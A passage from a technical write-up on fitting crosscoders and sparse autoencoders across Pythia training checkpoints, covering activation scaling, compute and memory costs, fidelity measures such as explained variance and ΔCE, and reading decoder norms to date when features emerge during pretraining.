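$$\tilde a^{\theta}(x)=\frac{s}{\mathbb{E}_x\lVert a^{\theta}(x)\rVert}\,a^{\theta}(x)$$

Each checkpoint has a single scaling factor, which is the target length $s$ divided by that checkpoint's average activation length over a sample of tokens. The target length is the same for every checkpoint. Because the factor doesn't vary between tokens, an activation twice as long as another from the same checkpoint stays twice as long after scaling.

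The decoder norms are then in scaled units, so a norm of 1.5 at two checkpoints is the same length relative to the typical activation at each, even if the unscaled lengths differ greatly. The relative length is more useful for most questions about training. A penalty coefficient tuned for one value of $s$ will give a different sparsity at another, because doubling $s$ multiplies the squared errors by four but an L1 penalty only by two. With a tanh penalty, $s$ determines which contributions count as small.

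Activations with the same average length can still vary by different amounts between tokens, as GPT-2's long position embeddings showed. Researchers could check for this by measuring the variance at each checkpoint after scaling. If the variance differs greatly between checkpoints, a rising norm may partly reflect one dominant component shrinking.

Ge and colleagues start each encoder as the transpose of its decoder, so that a latent initially responds to the same direction it writes. They use identical starting matrices for all 32 checkpoints and search for the initial decoder norm that gives the lowest loss before training begins. Every latent therefore starts with the same direction and norm at every checkpoint. Any rise or fall in its decoder norm across checkpoints in the finished dictionary comes from the fit to the activations, not from random differences between the starting decoders.

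A latent that never becomes active receives almost no training signal, so its norms stay close to the starting value they share across checkpoints. On a plot, it would look like a feature that the model had from the beginning and never lost. Researchers should remove these dead latents before counting how many features persist.

Ge and colleagues belong to OpenMOSS, a research team that publishes its training code. Its library, *Llamascopium*, supports crosscoders with either ReLU or JumpReLU and either an L1 or a tanh penalty, so a researcher could compare the two recipes on the same activations. An earlier version, *Language Model SAEs*, includes a function that estimates each source's average activation length, which the scaling requires.

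### Parameters, memory and storage

The largest dictionary for Pythia-160M has 98,304 latents. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector of 768 entries for each of the 32 checkpoints:

$$98{,}304\times 768\times 2\times 32\approx 4.8\text{ billion parameters}$$

That is about 30 times the size of the language model. The biases and thresholds add a few hundred thousand parameters. Even the smallest dictionary, with 6,144 latents, has about 300 million parameters.

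During training, Adam stores two running averages for each parameter, in addition to the parameter and its gradient. At 32 bits per number, this comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or about 77 GB for the largest dictionary. That would nearly fill an 80 GB graphics processor (GPU) before it held any activations.

Storage can be an even larger obstacle. If a researcher saves the activations in advance, 800 million tokens with 768 entries at each of 32 checkpoints take up 39 TB at 16 bits per entry. The same calculation for the other main setups gives:

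| Setup | Parameters | Memory for weights and optimiser | Saved activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 98,304 latents, 32 checkpoints | 4.8 billion | 77 GB | 39 TB |
| Pythia-6.9B, 32,768 latents, 32 checkpoints | 8.6 billion | 137 GB | 210 TB |
| Pythia-1B, 16,384 latents, 3 checkpoints | 0.2 billion | 3 GB | 5 TB |

A researcher can avoid storing activations by running the checkpoints while the crosscoder trains and discarding each batch of activations after use. This is practical for Pythia-160M, because the weights of 32 checkpoints take up only about 10 GB at 16 bits, but the same number of Pythia-6.9B checkpoints would need more than 400 GB. Saving the activations lets researchers fit dictionaries of other sizes or with other seeds without running all the checkpoints again.

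Bayazit and colleagues estimate that fitting a crosscoder to a pair of 1-billion-parameter checkpoints took about 6 hours on one 80 GB A100 GPU, and fitting one to a triplet took about 12. They fitted three pairs and one triplet for each of three model families, with three seeds each, for a total of roughly 270 GPU-hours, which a university group could afford.

Fitting the largest 32-checkpoint dictionary takes about 48 times as much arithmetic as fitting a triplet dictionary for Pythia-1B, because it has 24 times as many parameters and uses twice as many tokens. If time grew in proportion, the fit would take nearly 600 A100-hours. This estimate is rough because the language models differ in size and GPUs process large matrices more efficiently. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the fit takes about 8% of the computation used to train Pythia-160M.

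Lindsey and colleagues point out that each training step of a crosscoder takes the same computation as a step for a set of separate SAEs, one per layer, each with as many latents as the crosscoder. The same holds for checkpoints. However, joint training may need more computation to reach a given loss. In their experiments with 18 layers, crosscoders were about half as efficient as separate SAEs when trained with large amounts of computation. They also tried limiting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, but this performed no better than a smaller ordinary crosscoder trained with the same computation. A window of neighbouring checkpoints would also split long feature histories across several latents.

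Because the encoders' outputs are added together, researchers can divide the work by checkpoint. Ge and colleagues assigned each process an equal share of the 32 checkpoints. With eight processes, for example, each would hold the encoders and decoders for four checkpoints, or about 600 million parameters. Each process computes its part of the pre-activation, and the processes then exchange these parts and add them up. Each process can then reconstruct the activations of its own checkpoints without needing those of the others, so it only needs to read its share of the files from disk.

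Bayazit and colleagues did not need this division because their dictionaries fit on one GPU. They expect difficulties with many checkpoints of models above 7 billion parameters, and suggest processing the checkpoints one at a time and summing their contributions to the code. This would reduce peak memory but not the total amount of arithmetic.

### Factorized crosscoders

The encoder and decoder weights are very repetitive if a latent's vectors are similar at neighbouring checkpoints. An ordinary crosscoder can't exploit this, because it stores every vector separately. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) addressed the same problem for crosscoders across layers. They treat the encoder matrices as one three-dimensional array, with axes for latents, activation entries and layers, and build it from much smaller pieces. They do the same for the decoders.

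The simpler of their two methods represents the weight for latent $i$, activation entry $j$ and layer $\ell$ as

$$E_{j,i,\ell}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}W_{jr}\,U_{ir}\,V_{\ell r}$$

The matrix $W$ holds $R$ directions shared by all the latents. Each latent has $R$ coefficients in $U$ that set how much of each direction it uses, and each layer has $R$ weights in $V$ that adjust the mixture. An ordinary block for $n$ latents, $d$ activation entries and $L$ layers has $n\times d\times L$ parameters, while the factorized version has $R\times(n+d+L)$. A smaller $R$ uses fewer parameters but allows less variety. The paper's other method, a tensor ring, replaces the individual coefficients and weights with small matrices, so the same layer pattern can affect different latents in different ways.

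For their main results, Demou and colleagues chose $R$ so that the factorized and ordinary crosscoders had the same number of parameters. The factorized ones reduced the reconstruction error by 25–50% on four models. They tested smaller versions only on Pythia-410M. With an eighth of the parameters, the simpler method's error was about 40% higher than at full size, but still close to that of the full-sized ordinary crosscoder. The tensor ring's error more than doubled. An eightfold reduction would shrink the largest Pythia-160M dictionary to about 600 million parameters, which would fit easily on one GPU.

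These experiments covered eight middle layers of a finished model, and results for checkpoints could be worse. Most latents in Ge and colleagues' dictionary change direction sharply around step 1,000, so vectors from before and after that point have little in common. The factorization also ties a latent's decoder norms together across checkpoints, so a small $R$ could smooth out a sudden onset or give many latents similar histories. A researcher would first need to compare the norm curves with those of an ordinary crosscoder on a small dictionary.

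Demou and colleagues combine the factorization with random masking. During training they hide each layer's activation from the encoder with a probability of 5%, but still require the decoder to reconstruct it. A latent that relies on a single layer fails whenever that layer is hidden, so training favours latents that draw on several. Masking is less suitable for studying pretraining because it would discourage latents that exist at only a few checkpoints, including the short-lived ones a researcher may be looking for. The factorization works without masking, and reconstructed slightly better that way.

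The problem that motivated the masking could also affect crosscoders trained on checkpoints. Demou and colleagues measured how much each latent's activation changed when they set one layer's input to zero. In ordinary crosscoders trained on eight layers, the decoder norms were spread almost evenly, but the activation depended on only about two layers on average. The loss does not require a latent's activation to depend on every layer it helps reconstruct. A crosscoder trained on checkpoints could compute a latent's activation mostly from one or two of them, while the latent's decoder norms suggest that it is present at all of them. Researchers can test for this after training by setting each checkpoint's input to zero in turn and recording how the latent activations change.

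## Measuring what joint fitting costs in fidelity

A crosscoder has to describe every checkpoint with one set of latents, so it may reconstruct a given checkpoint's activations less accurately than an SAE fitted to that checkpoint alone. Any loss of accuracy can distort the feature histories that researchers read from the crosscoder, because if it misses a feature at one checkpoint, the model appears not to have had that feature.

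The two main studies give different impressions of how much joint fitting reduces fidelity. Ge and colleagues found almost no reduction in Pythia-160M, while the dictionaries of Bayazit and colleagues clearly worsen the predictions of the most heavily trained checkpoints.

### Four measurements at each checkpoint

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary. For checkpoint $\theta$ it is

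$$\text{EV}^{\theta}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\lVert a^{\theta}(x)-\hat a^{\theta}(x)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}_x\lVert a^{\theta}(x)-\bar a^{\theta}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar a^{\theta}$ is the checkpoint's average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the average scores 0.

Explained variance means little without L0, because a dictionary can usually reconstruct more accurately by activating more latents. The gate in Ge and colleagues' crosscoder gives each checkpoint its own L0. Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoder has no gate, so its L0 overstates how many latents help to reconstruct a given checkpoint, because it also counts latents whose decoder vectors are almost zero at that checkpoint.

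ΔCE measures how reconstruction error affects the model's predictions. The researcher runs a checkpoint on held-out text, replaces the activation with its reconstruction, and runs the remaining layers. ΔCE is the resulting rise in cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the true next token, measured in nats (units of the natural logarithm). The effect of an error depends on how later layers use the direction it lies in. They may ignore that direction entirely, but if they rely on it, even a small error can raise cross-entropy a lot. Explained variance can miss such errors. When He and colleagues fitted dictionaries to output weights, one dictionary preserved the general pattern of the model's scores but got their scale wrong, which raised cross-entropy by 3.76 nats.

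The number of dead latents depends on how much text the researcher checks. Bayazit and colleagues used a validation set of about 120,000 tokens. A latent that is active on one token in 100,000 has roughly a 30% chance of never activating in a sample that size. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), a paper on comparing models before and after fine-tuning, uses a stricter definition and counts a latent as dead only if it has been inactive for 10 million training tokens.

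An average over checkpoints can hide a poor fit at one of them. If a dictionary explains 90% of the variance at 31 of 32 checkpoints and 50% at the remaining one, the average is still 89%. Most of the usual 32 checkpoints come from early training, so the average mostly describes that period.

### When one direction dominates the variance

A high explained variance can also hide errors within a single checkpoint. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few entries of the activation become extremely large on certain tokens. In the middle layer of the fully trained Pythia-160M, one direction accounts for 93% of the variance, and the share is about 96% in Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. A dictionary that reconstructed only this direction would have an explained variance of about 0.93 or more.

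SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of their error lies outside it. If $w_1$ is the direction's share of the variance, the unexplained part of the remaining variance is approximately

$$1-\text{EV}_{\text{rest}}\approx\frac{1-\text{EV}}{1-w_1}$$

For Pythia-160M, excluding the dominant direction multiplies the unexplained share of variance by about 15, so an explained variance of 0.99 would leave roughly 15% of the remaining variance unexplained. The most extreme case Delisle and Tan found was Qwen-2.5-7B, where their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

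This matters for comparisons across training because the model learns to produce these large activations. An untrained checkpoint probably has no such direction, so the same score could mean a good fit early in training and a poor one later. Researchers should therefore compute $w_1$ and the corrected measure separately for each checkpoint. Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before fitting the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. This reduced the error outside that direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested.

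### Crosscoders and separate autoencoders on the same checkpoints

Ge and colleagues trained an SAE on each checkpoint with the same settings and hyperparameters as the crosscoder. The crosscoder and the SAEs had similar explained variance and L0 at each checkpoint. In the paper's plots, explained variance ranges from roughly 0.80 to 0.98 over the course of training, and L0 ranges from roughly 20 to 120.

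The comparison at the final checkpoint also covered the whole tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. Explained variance rose from about 0.87 to 0.91 as L0 increased from about 60 to 180, and the crosscoder did slightly better than the SAEs. The difference is small compared with the 9–13% of the variance that both methods leave unexplained.

These scores are lower than the 0.93 that the dominant direction alone would give in Delisle and Tan's data. The two groups must therefore have selected their activations or calculated explained variance differently, so the correction doesn't directly apply to Ge and colleagues' figures. The choice of tokens alone can make a large difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, Delisle and Tan found that leaving out the first token of each text reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%.

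Other layers gave comparable results. The crosscoders for Pythia-160M's 12 layers explained about 86% to 96% of the variance, with an L0 of about 50 to 90. At layer 6, larger dictionaries explained more variance with a lower L0.

The crosscoder does surprisingly well, given that each SAE can use its whole dictionary for one checkpoint. One explanation is that many latents are useful at many checkpoints, so sharing them loses little fidelity. Another is that the crosscoder's encoder has more information, because it receives a token's activations from all 32 checkpoints, while an SAE's encoder receives them from only one.

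When two features overlap in the final checkpoint's activations, an SAE may activate the wrong latent. If an earlier checkpoint separates them clearly, the crosscoder can use the earlier activation to select the right latent and reconstruct the final activation more accurately. This would raise explained variance without making the dictionary a better description of the final model. The crosscoder's slight advantage at the final checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that joint fitting does not reduce fidelity.

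Results for crosscoders across layers are less favourable. Demou and colleagues compared ordinary crosscoders for eight layers against separate SAEs trained with the same hyperparameters. The crosscoders had higher reconstruction error in all four models, by about 20% in GPT-2 and more than 100% in Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-410M, explained variance barely changed, from 0.992 to 0.986, but the average cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions fell from 0.94 to 0.87.

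Different sparsity rules may explain part of the disagreement. Demou and colleagues' crosscoder keeps an average of 64 latents per token, shared across all eight layers. Ge and colleagues' gate allows different latents to be active at different checkpoints, so the number of latents a token uses over the whole run can exceed the L0 at any one checkpoint.

### The rise in prediction loss

Bayazit and colleagues measured accuracy by ΔCE. Their results, averaged over three seeds, are below, with the ΔCE values in the same order as the checkpoints:

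| Model | Checkpoints, in training tokens | ΔCE in nats | Dead latents (of 16,384) | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B | 0.00, 0.07 | 9 | 88 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B | 0.05, 0.18 | 1 | 214 |
| Pythia-1B | 4B, 286B | 0.15, 0.48 | 9 | 190 |
| Pythia-1B | 1B, 4B, 286B | 0.03, 0.16, 0.54 | 19 | 215 |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B | 0.08, 0.20 | 0 | 184 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B | 0.14, 0.21 | 0 | 227 |
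| OLMo-1B | 33B, 3T | 0.16, 0.35 | 425 | 182 |
| OLMo-1B | 4B, 33B, 3T | 0.12, 0.18, 0.43 | 101 | 225 |
| BLOOM-1B | 550M, 6B | 0.10, 0.20 | 6 | 211 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6B, 55B | 0.14, 0.29 | 8 | 112 |
| BLOOM-1B | 55B, 341B | 0.18, 0.18 | 12 | 96 |
| BLOOM-1B | 6B, 55B, 341B | 0.13, 0.20, 0.22 | 19 | 118 |

ΔCE grows with training in every triplet. The largest value, 0.54 nats at the end of Pythia's training, multiplies the model's perplexity by $e^{0.54}$, or about 1.7. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so this is like going from 10 options to about 17.

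Bayazit and colleagues describe ΔCE as mostly below 0.2, rising to about 0.35 when the checkpoints are far apart in training. Most values in the table are indeed below 0.2 (17 of 27), but three are well above 0.35, all for the final checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo. The table is therefore a better guide than the description for anyone using these dictionaries to study what the finished models learned.

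Bayazit and colleagues attribute the low values for early checkpoints to the already high loss of these checkpoints. At 128 million tokens, Pythia-1B still performs at chance on subject–verb agreement, and its predictions may hardly depend on the middle layer, so even a poor reconstruction could give a ΔCE of 0.00. The low values are therefore weak support for Bayazit and colleagues' conclusion that their crosscoders work well on very early checkpoints, especially since they note that earlier research found that SAEs work poorly on fully random models.

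A researcher can check this by measuring how much the loss rises when zeros replace the activation. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses this as the baseline for the share of cross-entropy recovered:

$$\text{CE recovered}=\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\text{CE}_{\text{recon}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}-\text{CE}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The three losses are measured with the original activation, the reconstruction and zeros. Suppose an early checkpoint has losses of 7.00, 7.03 and 7.05, in that order. ΔCE, the increase in loss from using the reconstruction, is only 0.03, but the reconstruction recovers just 40% of what the layer contributes. At a late checkpoint with losses of 2.5, 3.0 and 10.5, the reconstruction would recover 94% but raise perplexity by 65%. A poor fit can look good on either measure, so it's best to report both.

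Researchers can also interpret ΔCE at a late checkpoint, such as the final one, by finding the earlier checkpoint whose normal loss equals the late checkpoint's loss with the reconstruction inserted. If the match is step 5,000, inserting the reconstruction raises the loss by as much as training lowered it after that step.

### What a third checkpoint adds

Comparing the pairs with the triplets gives a rough estimate of how much adding one more checkpoint reduces fidelity. At the end of Pythia's training, ΔCE is 0.48 in the pair and 0.54 in the triplet, so adding the checkpoint at 1 billion tokens raises it by 0.06 nats, or about 6% in perplexity. The corresponding increases are 0.08 for OLMo and 0.04 for BLOOM. The triplets also have more active latents than these pairs, which should have lowered their ΔCE, so the increases would probably be somewhat larger at equal sparsity.

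Of the 0.54 nats, 0.48 were therefore present before the third checkpoint was added. The L1 penalty, the dictionary size and the second checkpoint could all have contributed to that 0.48. Bayazit and colleagues did not include an SAE fitted to the final checkpoint alone, which would have shown how much of the loss comes from joint fitting.

A checkpoint's ΔCE seems to depend on which other checkpoints share its dictionary, as well as how many. Six checkpoints in the table appear in two pairs, once with an earlier partner and once with a later one, and all six have a lower ΔCE with the later partner. For example, BLOOM's ΔCE at 55 billion tokens is 0.29 when paired with the checkpoint at 6 billion and 0.18 when paired with the one at 341 billion. Four of the six also have a lower L0 in the later pair, so extra active latents can't explain the pattern. The later checkpoint may help the shared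 encoder choose better latents for the earlier one. The differences are often only a few hundredths of a nat, so the consistency across models is more convincing than any single comparison.

Few latents are dead except in OLMo's last pair, and even there the 425 that were never active make up only 2.6% of the dictionary. Bayazit and colleagues link dead latents to large differences in training between the checkpoints. That can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia's last pair had only 9 dead latents even though its training data grew about 70-fold, compared with about 90-fold for OLMo.

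### Designing a fair comparison

The two studies measured different things, so their results don't contradict each other. Ge and colleagues reported explained variance and compared their crosscoders with separate SAEs, while Bayazit and colleagues reported ΔCE without that comparison. The models, penalties and dictionary sizes also differed. Joint fitting may reduce fidelity only slightly in both cases, and the L1 dictionaries might lose nearly as much if trained on a single checkpoint.

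A fair test would use the same model, layer, text, scaling, activation function and penalty for every dictionary. It would compare SAEs for individual checkpoints with crosscoders for 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 checkpoints, always including the final checkpoint in the crosscoder's set. Plotting ΔCE at the final checkpoint against the number of checkpoints would show how fidelity falls as checkpoints are added. Ge and colleagues have already fitted crosscoders with 24,576 latents to 16 and 32 checkpoints, so measuring ΔCE for those two would be an easy first step.

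The comparison should cover a range of sparsity levels, because the same penalty coefficient can give two dictionaries different L0 values. For the crosscoders, it should also include the number of distinct latents that a token activates at one or more checkpoints. This would show whether a low L0 at each checkpoint depends on using different latents at different checkpoints.

Parameter counts are harder to match. On Pythia-160M, an SAE with 24,576 latents has about 38 million parameters, while a crosscoder of the same width for 32 checkpoints has 1.2 billion. That equals the total for 32 such SAEs, so the counts match when the comparison covers all the checkpoints. At the final checkpoint alone, the crosscoder has 32 times as many parameters as the SAE. An SAE with 786,432 latents would match the crosscoder's count, but it would probably divide concepts much more finely. It seems better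 to keep the number of latents equal and state the difference in parameters.

The joint encoder reads activations from every checkpoint, so a separate control should test whether its accuracy on one checkpoint depends on the others. A researcher can freeze the crosscoder's decoder for one checkpoint and train a new encoder that reads only that checkpoint's activations. If explained variance stays about the same at equal L0, the latents describe that checkpoint well without information from the others. A large drop would suggest that the crosscoder's accuracy depended on activations from other checkpoints.

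### Accepting or rejecting a dictionary

How much error is acceptable depends on the question, and a dictionary may be good enough for some checkpoints but not others. Before interpreting its latents, a researcher should make these checks on held-out text:

- Calculate explained variance, L0 and ΔCE separately for every checkpoint. If one checkpoint fits much worse than its neighbours, refit the dictionary or draw no conclusions from changes at that point.
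- Measure the share of variance along the largest direction. If it is high, judge the fit by the variance outside that direction.
- Replace the activations with zeros at each checkpoint. Where this barely raises the loss, a low ΔCE is not evidence of a good fit.
- Fit separate SAEs to at least an early, a middle and the final checkpoint, and compare them with the crosscoder at the same L0. If the SAEs have a much lower ΔCE, try a wider dictionary or fewer checkpoints.
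- Count dead latents on several million tokens and exclude them. If they make up a large part of the dictionary, change the training settings and refit.
- Repeat the fit with another seed. Treat differences between checkpoints that are no larger than the differences between seeds as noise.
- Run the task of interest with the reconstruction inserted. If the model no longer prefers "are" to "is" after a plural subject, reject the dictionary for studying agreement at that checkpoint, whatever its average scores.

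## Reading decoder norms to date when a latent becomes active

If a dictionary fits every checkpoint well enough, a researcher can read a latent's history from its decoder norms. Ge and colleagues found that most latents in Pythia begin to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

### Why the norm falls towards zero

A latent's decoder vector at one checkpoint affects the loss only at that checkpoint. Suppose the rest of the dictionary stays fixed. Let $f$ be the latent's activation, $d$ its decoder vector at this checkpoint, and $r$ the part of the model's activation that the other latents and the bias leave unexplained. With an L1 penalty, training chooses $d$ to minimise

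$$\mathbb{E}\lVert r-f\,d\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f]\,\lVert d\rVert$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. The best vector has length

$$\lVert d\rVert=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\lVert\mathbb{E}[f\,r]\rVert-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[f]/2}{\mathbb{E}[f^2]}\right)$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[f\,r]$ is large if the unexplained part points in a consistent direction whenever the latent is active. If the model does not represent the feature at a checkpoint, there is no consistent direction, so the average nearly cancels out and the best length is zero.

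The formula is simplest for a latent that always has the same value when active. If the unexplained part has an average component of length $m$ on the tokens where the latent is active, the latent contributes a vector of length $m-\lambda/2$, or nothing if that is negative. With $\lambda=2$, a component of length 5 gives a contribution of 4, while one of length 0.8 gives none. A faint early version of a feature can therefore have a decoder norm of zero, so the feature may seem to appear later than it did.

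The tanh penalty and gate that Ge and colleagues used leave small positive decoder norms instead of exact zeros, so the threshold for dating when a latent becomes active has to be above those norms.

### Shape and height

The loss depends only on the product of a latent's activation and its decoder vectors, so it does not determine the overall scale of the norms. But the checkpoints share one activation, so any rescaling must change all of the latent's norms by the same factor. He et al. conclude that only the shape of a norm history is meaningful. A fourfold rise in one latent's norm between two checkpoints is therefore evidence about the model, but a difference in norm between two latents is not.

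Researchers usually divide each latent's decoder norms by their maximum across checkpoints, so that every latent's history peaks at 1. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they plotted latents across layers. Dividing lets researchers compare the shapes of the histories but hides how much each latent contributes to the reconstruction, since strong and barely used latents have the same peak. To compare sizes, a researcher can multiply each original norm by the latent's average activation when it is active. This product doesn't change if the decoder norms are scaled up and the activations are scaled down by the same factor.

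### Onset, peak, steepness and lifetime

Consider an invented latent with these decoder norms at six Pythia checkpoints:

| Step | 0 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Divided by the maximum | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The onset is the first checkpoint at which the norm passes the threshold. This latent's onset is step 2,000 with a threshold of 0.3 on the divided norms, but step 1,000, about 2 billion training tokens earlier, with a threshold of 0.2. Neither threshold is more correct, so a study should give its threshold and repeat the count with at least one alternative.

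An onset is also better reported as an interval. With the threshold at 0.3, the norm could have crossed it at any point after step 1,000 and up to step 2,000. Requiring the norm to stay above the threshold for two checkpoints in a row would prevent one noisy value from counting as an onset.

The peak, the checkpoint with the largest norm, is step 5,000. Finding it requires no threshold, but small errors can move it a long way if the norm is nearly flat for much of training. When He et al. fitted dictionaries to output weights, the median peak ranged from step 0 to step 8,000 depending on the dictionary's width and sparsity, although refits with a new seed agreed to within about one checkpoint.

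Ge and colleagues measured steepness, or how quickly a latent forms, as the time from first emergence to peak. For the invented latent, this is 3,000 steps with a threshold of 0.3. This measure can make a sudden rise look slow. The invented latent reaches three quarters of its maximum by step 2,000, then takes until step 5,000 to gain the last quarter.

Lifetime is the number of checkpoints at which the norm exceeds the threshold, often given as a share of all checkpoints. Ge and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3. The latent in the table has a lifetime of three checkpoints out of six. Their formula as written does not divide the decoder norm by its maximum, and anyone reusing it should divide first. Without that division, if this latent had norms half as high and activations twice as large, its norm would never exceed 0.3 and its lifetime would be zero, even though the model had not changed.

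A latent's lifetime is the share of checkpoints at which it is present. Most of the usual 32 checkpoints come from early training, so lifetime isn't proportional to training time. A latent that appears at step 34,000 and lasts to the end is present for three quarters of training but at only 9 of 32 checkpoints, a lifetime of 28%. One that is present from the start and disappears after step 9,000 has a lifetime of 63%, although it lasts for only about 6% of training.

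### Comparing two checkpoints with RelDec

With only two checkpoints there is no curve to date, but the two norms can still be compared. Bayazit and colleagues use the relative decoder norm, or RelDec, which they take from Lindsey and colleagues. For latent $i$ and checkpoints $c_1$ and $c_2$ it is

$$\text{RelDec}_i=\frac{\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_2}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_1}\rVert+\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_2}\rVert}$$

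A RelDec near 0 means the latent belongs mostly to the first checkpoint, and a RelDec near 1 means it belongs mostly to the second. Equal norms give 0.5. Rescaling a latent changes both norms by the same factor, so computing RelDec doesn't require dividing by the maximum.

For the invented latent, RelDec is 0.76 between steps 1,000 and 143,000 and 0.52 between steps 2,000 and 143,000. The second value correctly suggests that both checkpoints have the latent, but it doesn't show the peak at step 5,000.

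Researchers choose where to draw the boundary between shared and specific latents. When Lindsey and colleagues compared activations before and after a feed-forward block, they counted latents with relative decoder norms between 0.3 and 0.7 as stable, and called these limits arbitrary. At either limit, one norm is 2.3 times the other. By that rule, a latent at 0.76 would count as specific to the later checkpoint, although it already has a quarter of its maximum norm at the earlier one. RelDec also doesn't measure whether a latent affects any particular task, which is why Bayazit and colleagues prefer a similar ratio based on ablation.

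### Checking the norms against linear probes

The decoder norms come from fitting all the checkpoints jointly, so they need an independent check. Ge and colleagues checked them with linear probes, which predict a quantity from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. They fitted each probe to the activations of a single checkpoint. If that checkpoint represents the feature behind a latent, the probe should predict the latent's activity with little error, and the latent's decoder norm at that checkpoint should be high.

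In a dictionary with 6,144 latents, the correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867, with a standard deviation of 0.153. For a typical latent, the norm is high at the checkpoints where a probe works well. Because a correlation cannot go below −1, which is less than one standard deviation from the mean, much of the spread must come from latents with weaker correlations.

The result is better evidence of a latent's presence than of exactly when it appeared. Suppose a latent's norm jumps at step 1,000 and its probe error drops at step 3,000, and both are otherwise flat across the 32 checkpoints. Their correlation would still be about −0.87, even though the two changes are two checkpoints apart. Larger dictionaries also contain narrower and rarer latents than a dictionary of 6,144 latents, and the norms of those latents might track probe error less closely.

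### Initialization latents and emergent latents

Ge and colleagues examined a dictionary with 98,304 latents for Pythia-160M and one with 32,768 for Pythia-6.9B. In both, most latents follow one of two patterns.

Initialization latents already have large norms in the untrained model. Their norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then decline gradually. These latents mostly respond to particular tokens, so a large norm at step 0 is not evidence of anything the model has learned.

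The dip at step 128 could be a side effect of scaling all checkpoints' activations to the same average length. If the model briefly developed one large component common to most tokens, scaling would shrink the initialization latents' contributions, as it did in GPT-2 because of its long position embeddings. Nobody has tested whether this explains the dip in Pythia. A simple first step would be to measure how much of each checkpoint's average length comes from its largest shared component.

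The decoder norms of emergent latents start near zero and begin to rise mainly around step 1,000. The norms peak at very different times, and some latents appear only late in training. Some form abruptly, while others form over a long period. Some researchers think that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small, sudden changes. The abrupt latents fit that idea, but the gradual ones suggest that it doesn't describe all of learning.

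Most emergent latents have lifetimes above 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum, because a latent that appears at step 1,000 and never fades is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. Pythia therefore keeps most of the features it forms early. Lifetime is less informative for features that form late, since even those that never fade have short lifetimes.

Ge and colleagues projected each latent's decoder vector at one checkpoint onto its vector at another, and found that most latents' directions turn by nearly a right angle around step 1,000. The vectors keep turning after that, but slowly enough that the final direction still resembles the one just after step 1,000.

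Much of the apparent turn at step 1,000 could be emergent latents acquiring a direction for the first time. The projections cover these latents, whose decoder vectors are close to zero before that step. The direction of such a short vector has almost no effect on the reconstruction, so it may carry little information about the model. Comparing only latents with large norms on both sides of step 1,000 would show whether the model moved its existing features to new directions at once.

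The gradual rotation later in training is more convincing because the norms are large by then. Lindsey and colleagues saw similar drift across layers, even where a latent's norm stayed high. The model's representation can therefore keep changing even when the norm history is flat.

### What forms early and what forms late

Ge and colleagues asked whether simple features form before complex ones. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random emergent latents from 1 to 5, based on the texts that activated each latent most. The ratings had a correlation of 0.309 with the time of the latent's peak (p = 0.002).

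The correlation between a latent's peak time and its complexity rating is probably real but modest. Peak time accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings, and with 100 latents the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.48. Because the correlation uses when latents peak, not when they first appear, a complex latent could begin to form as early as a simple one and keep growing for longer.

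A comparison of three well-known types of latent gives a clearer order. Ge and colleagues searched the Pythia-6.9B dictionary with simple rules and found:

- 230 previous-token latents, which respond according to the token just before the current one.
- 827 induction latents, which help the model continue a repeated sequence. If "Tron Legacy" has already occurred in a text, such a latent is active on a later "Tron" and helps to predict "Legacy". The rule excluded latents that were also active on the first "Tron".
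- 822 context-sensitive latents, which stay active through long stretches of one kind of text. They had to be active more than 4,000 times in their top 20 samples, but fewer than 2 million times in 100 million tokens.

Previous-token latents appear early, between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction and context-sensitive latents mostly appear between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The order makes sense because recognising a repeated pair of tokens requires information about which token came before another. Earlier research on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, found that induction heads rely on previous-token heads.

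The latents do not show when the heads themselves form, though. He and colleagues note that induction heads form roughly 1–2% of the way through training in large models, which would be about steps 1,400 to 2,900 in Pythia. Most of the induction latents appear well after that, possibly because the general copying mechanism forms first and the model takes much longer to develop representations for particular kinds of repeated text. The three types also make up less than 6% of the dictionary, so their order may not hold for the rest.

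### An early phase of learning token frequencies

The model's loss falls rapidly in the first few hundred steps, before most emergent latents appear. Ge and colleagues suggest that during this time the model learns simple statistics of the text, namely how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which.

They tested this with 10 million tokens of SlimPajama. From these they estimated the unigram distribution, which gives the frequency of each token, and the bigram distribution, which gives the probability of each token after a given previous token. They then measured how far the model's predictions $P$ were from the true frequencies $Q$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

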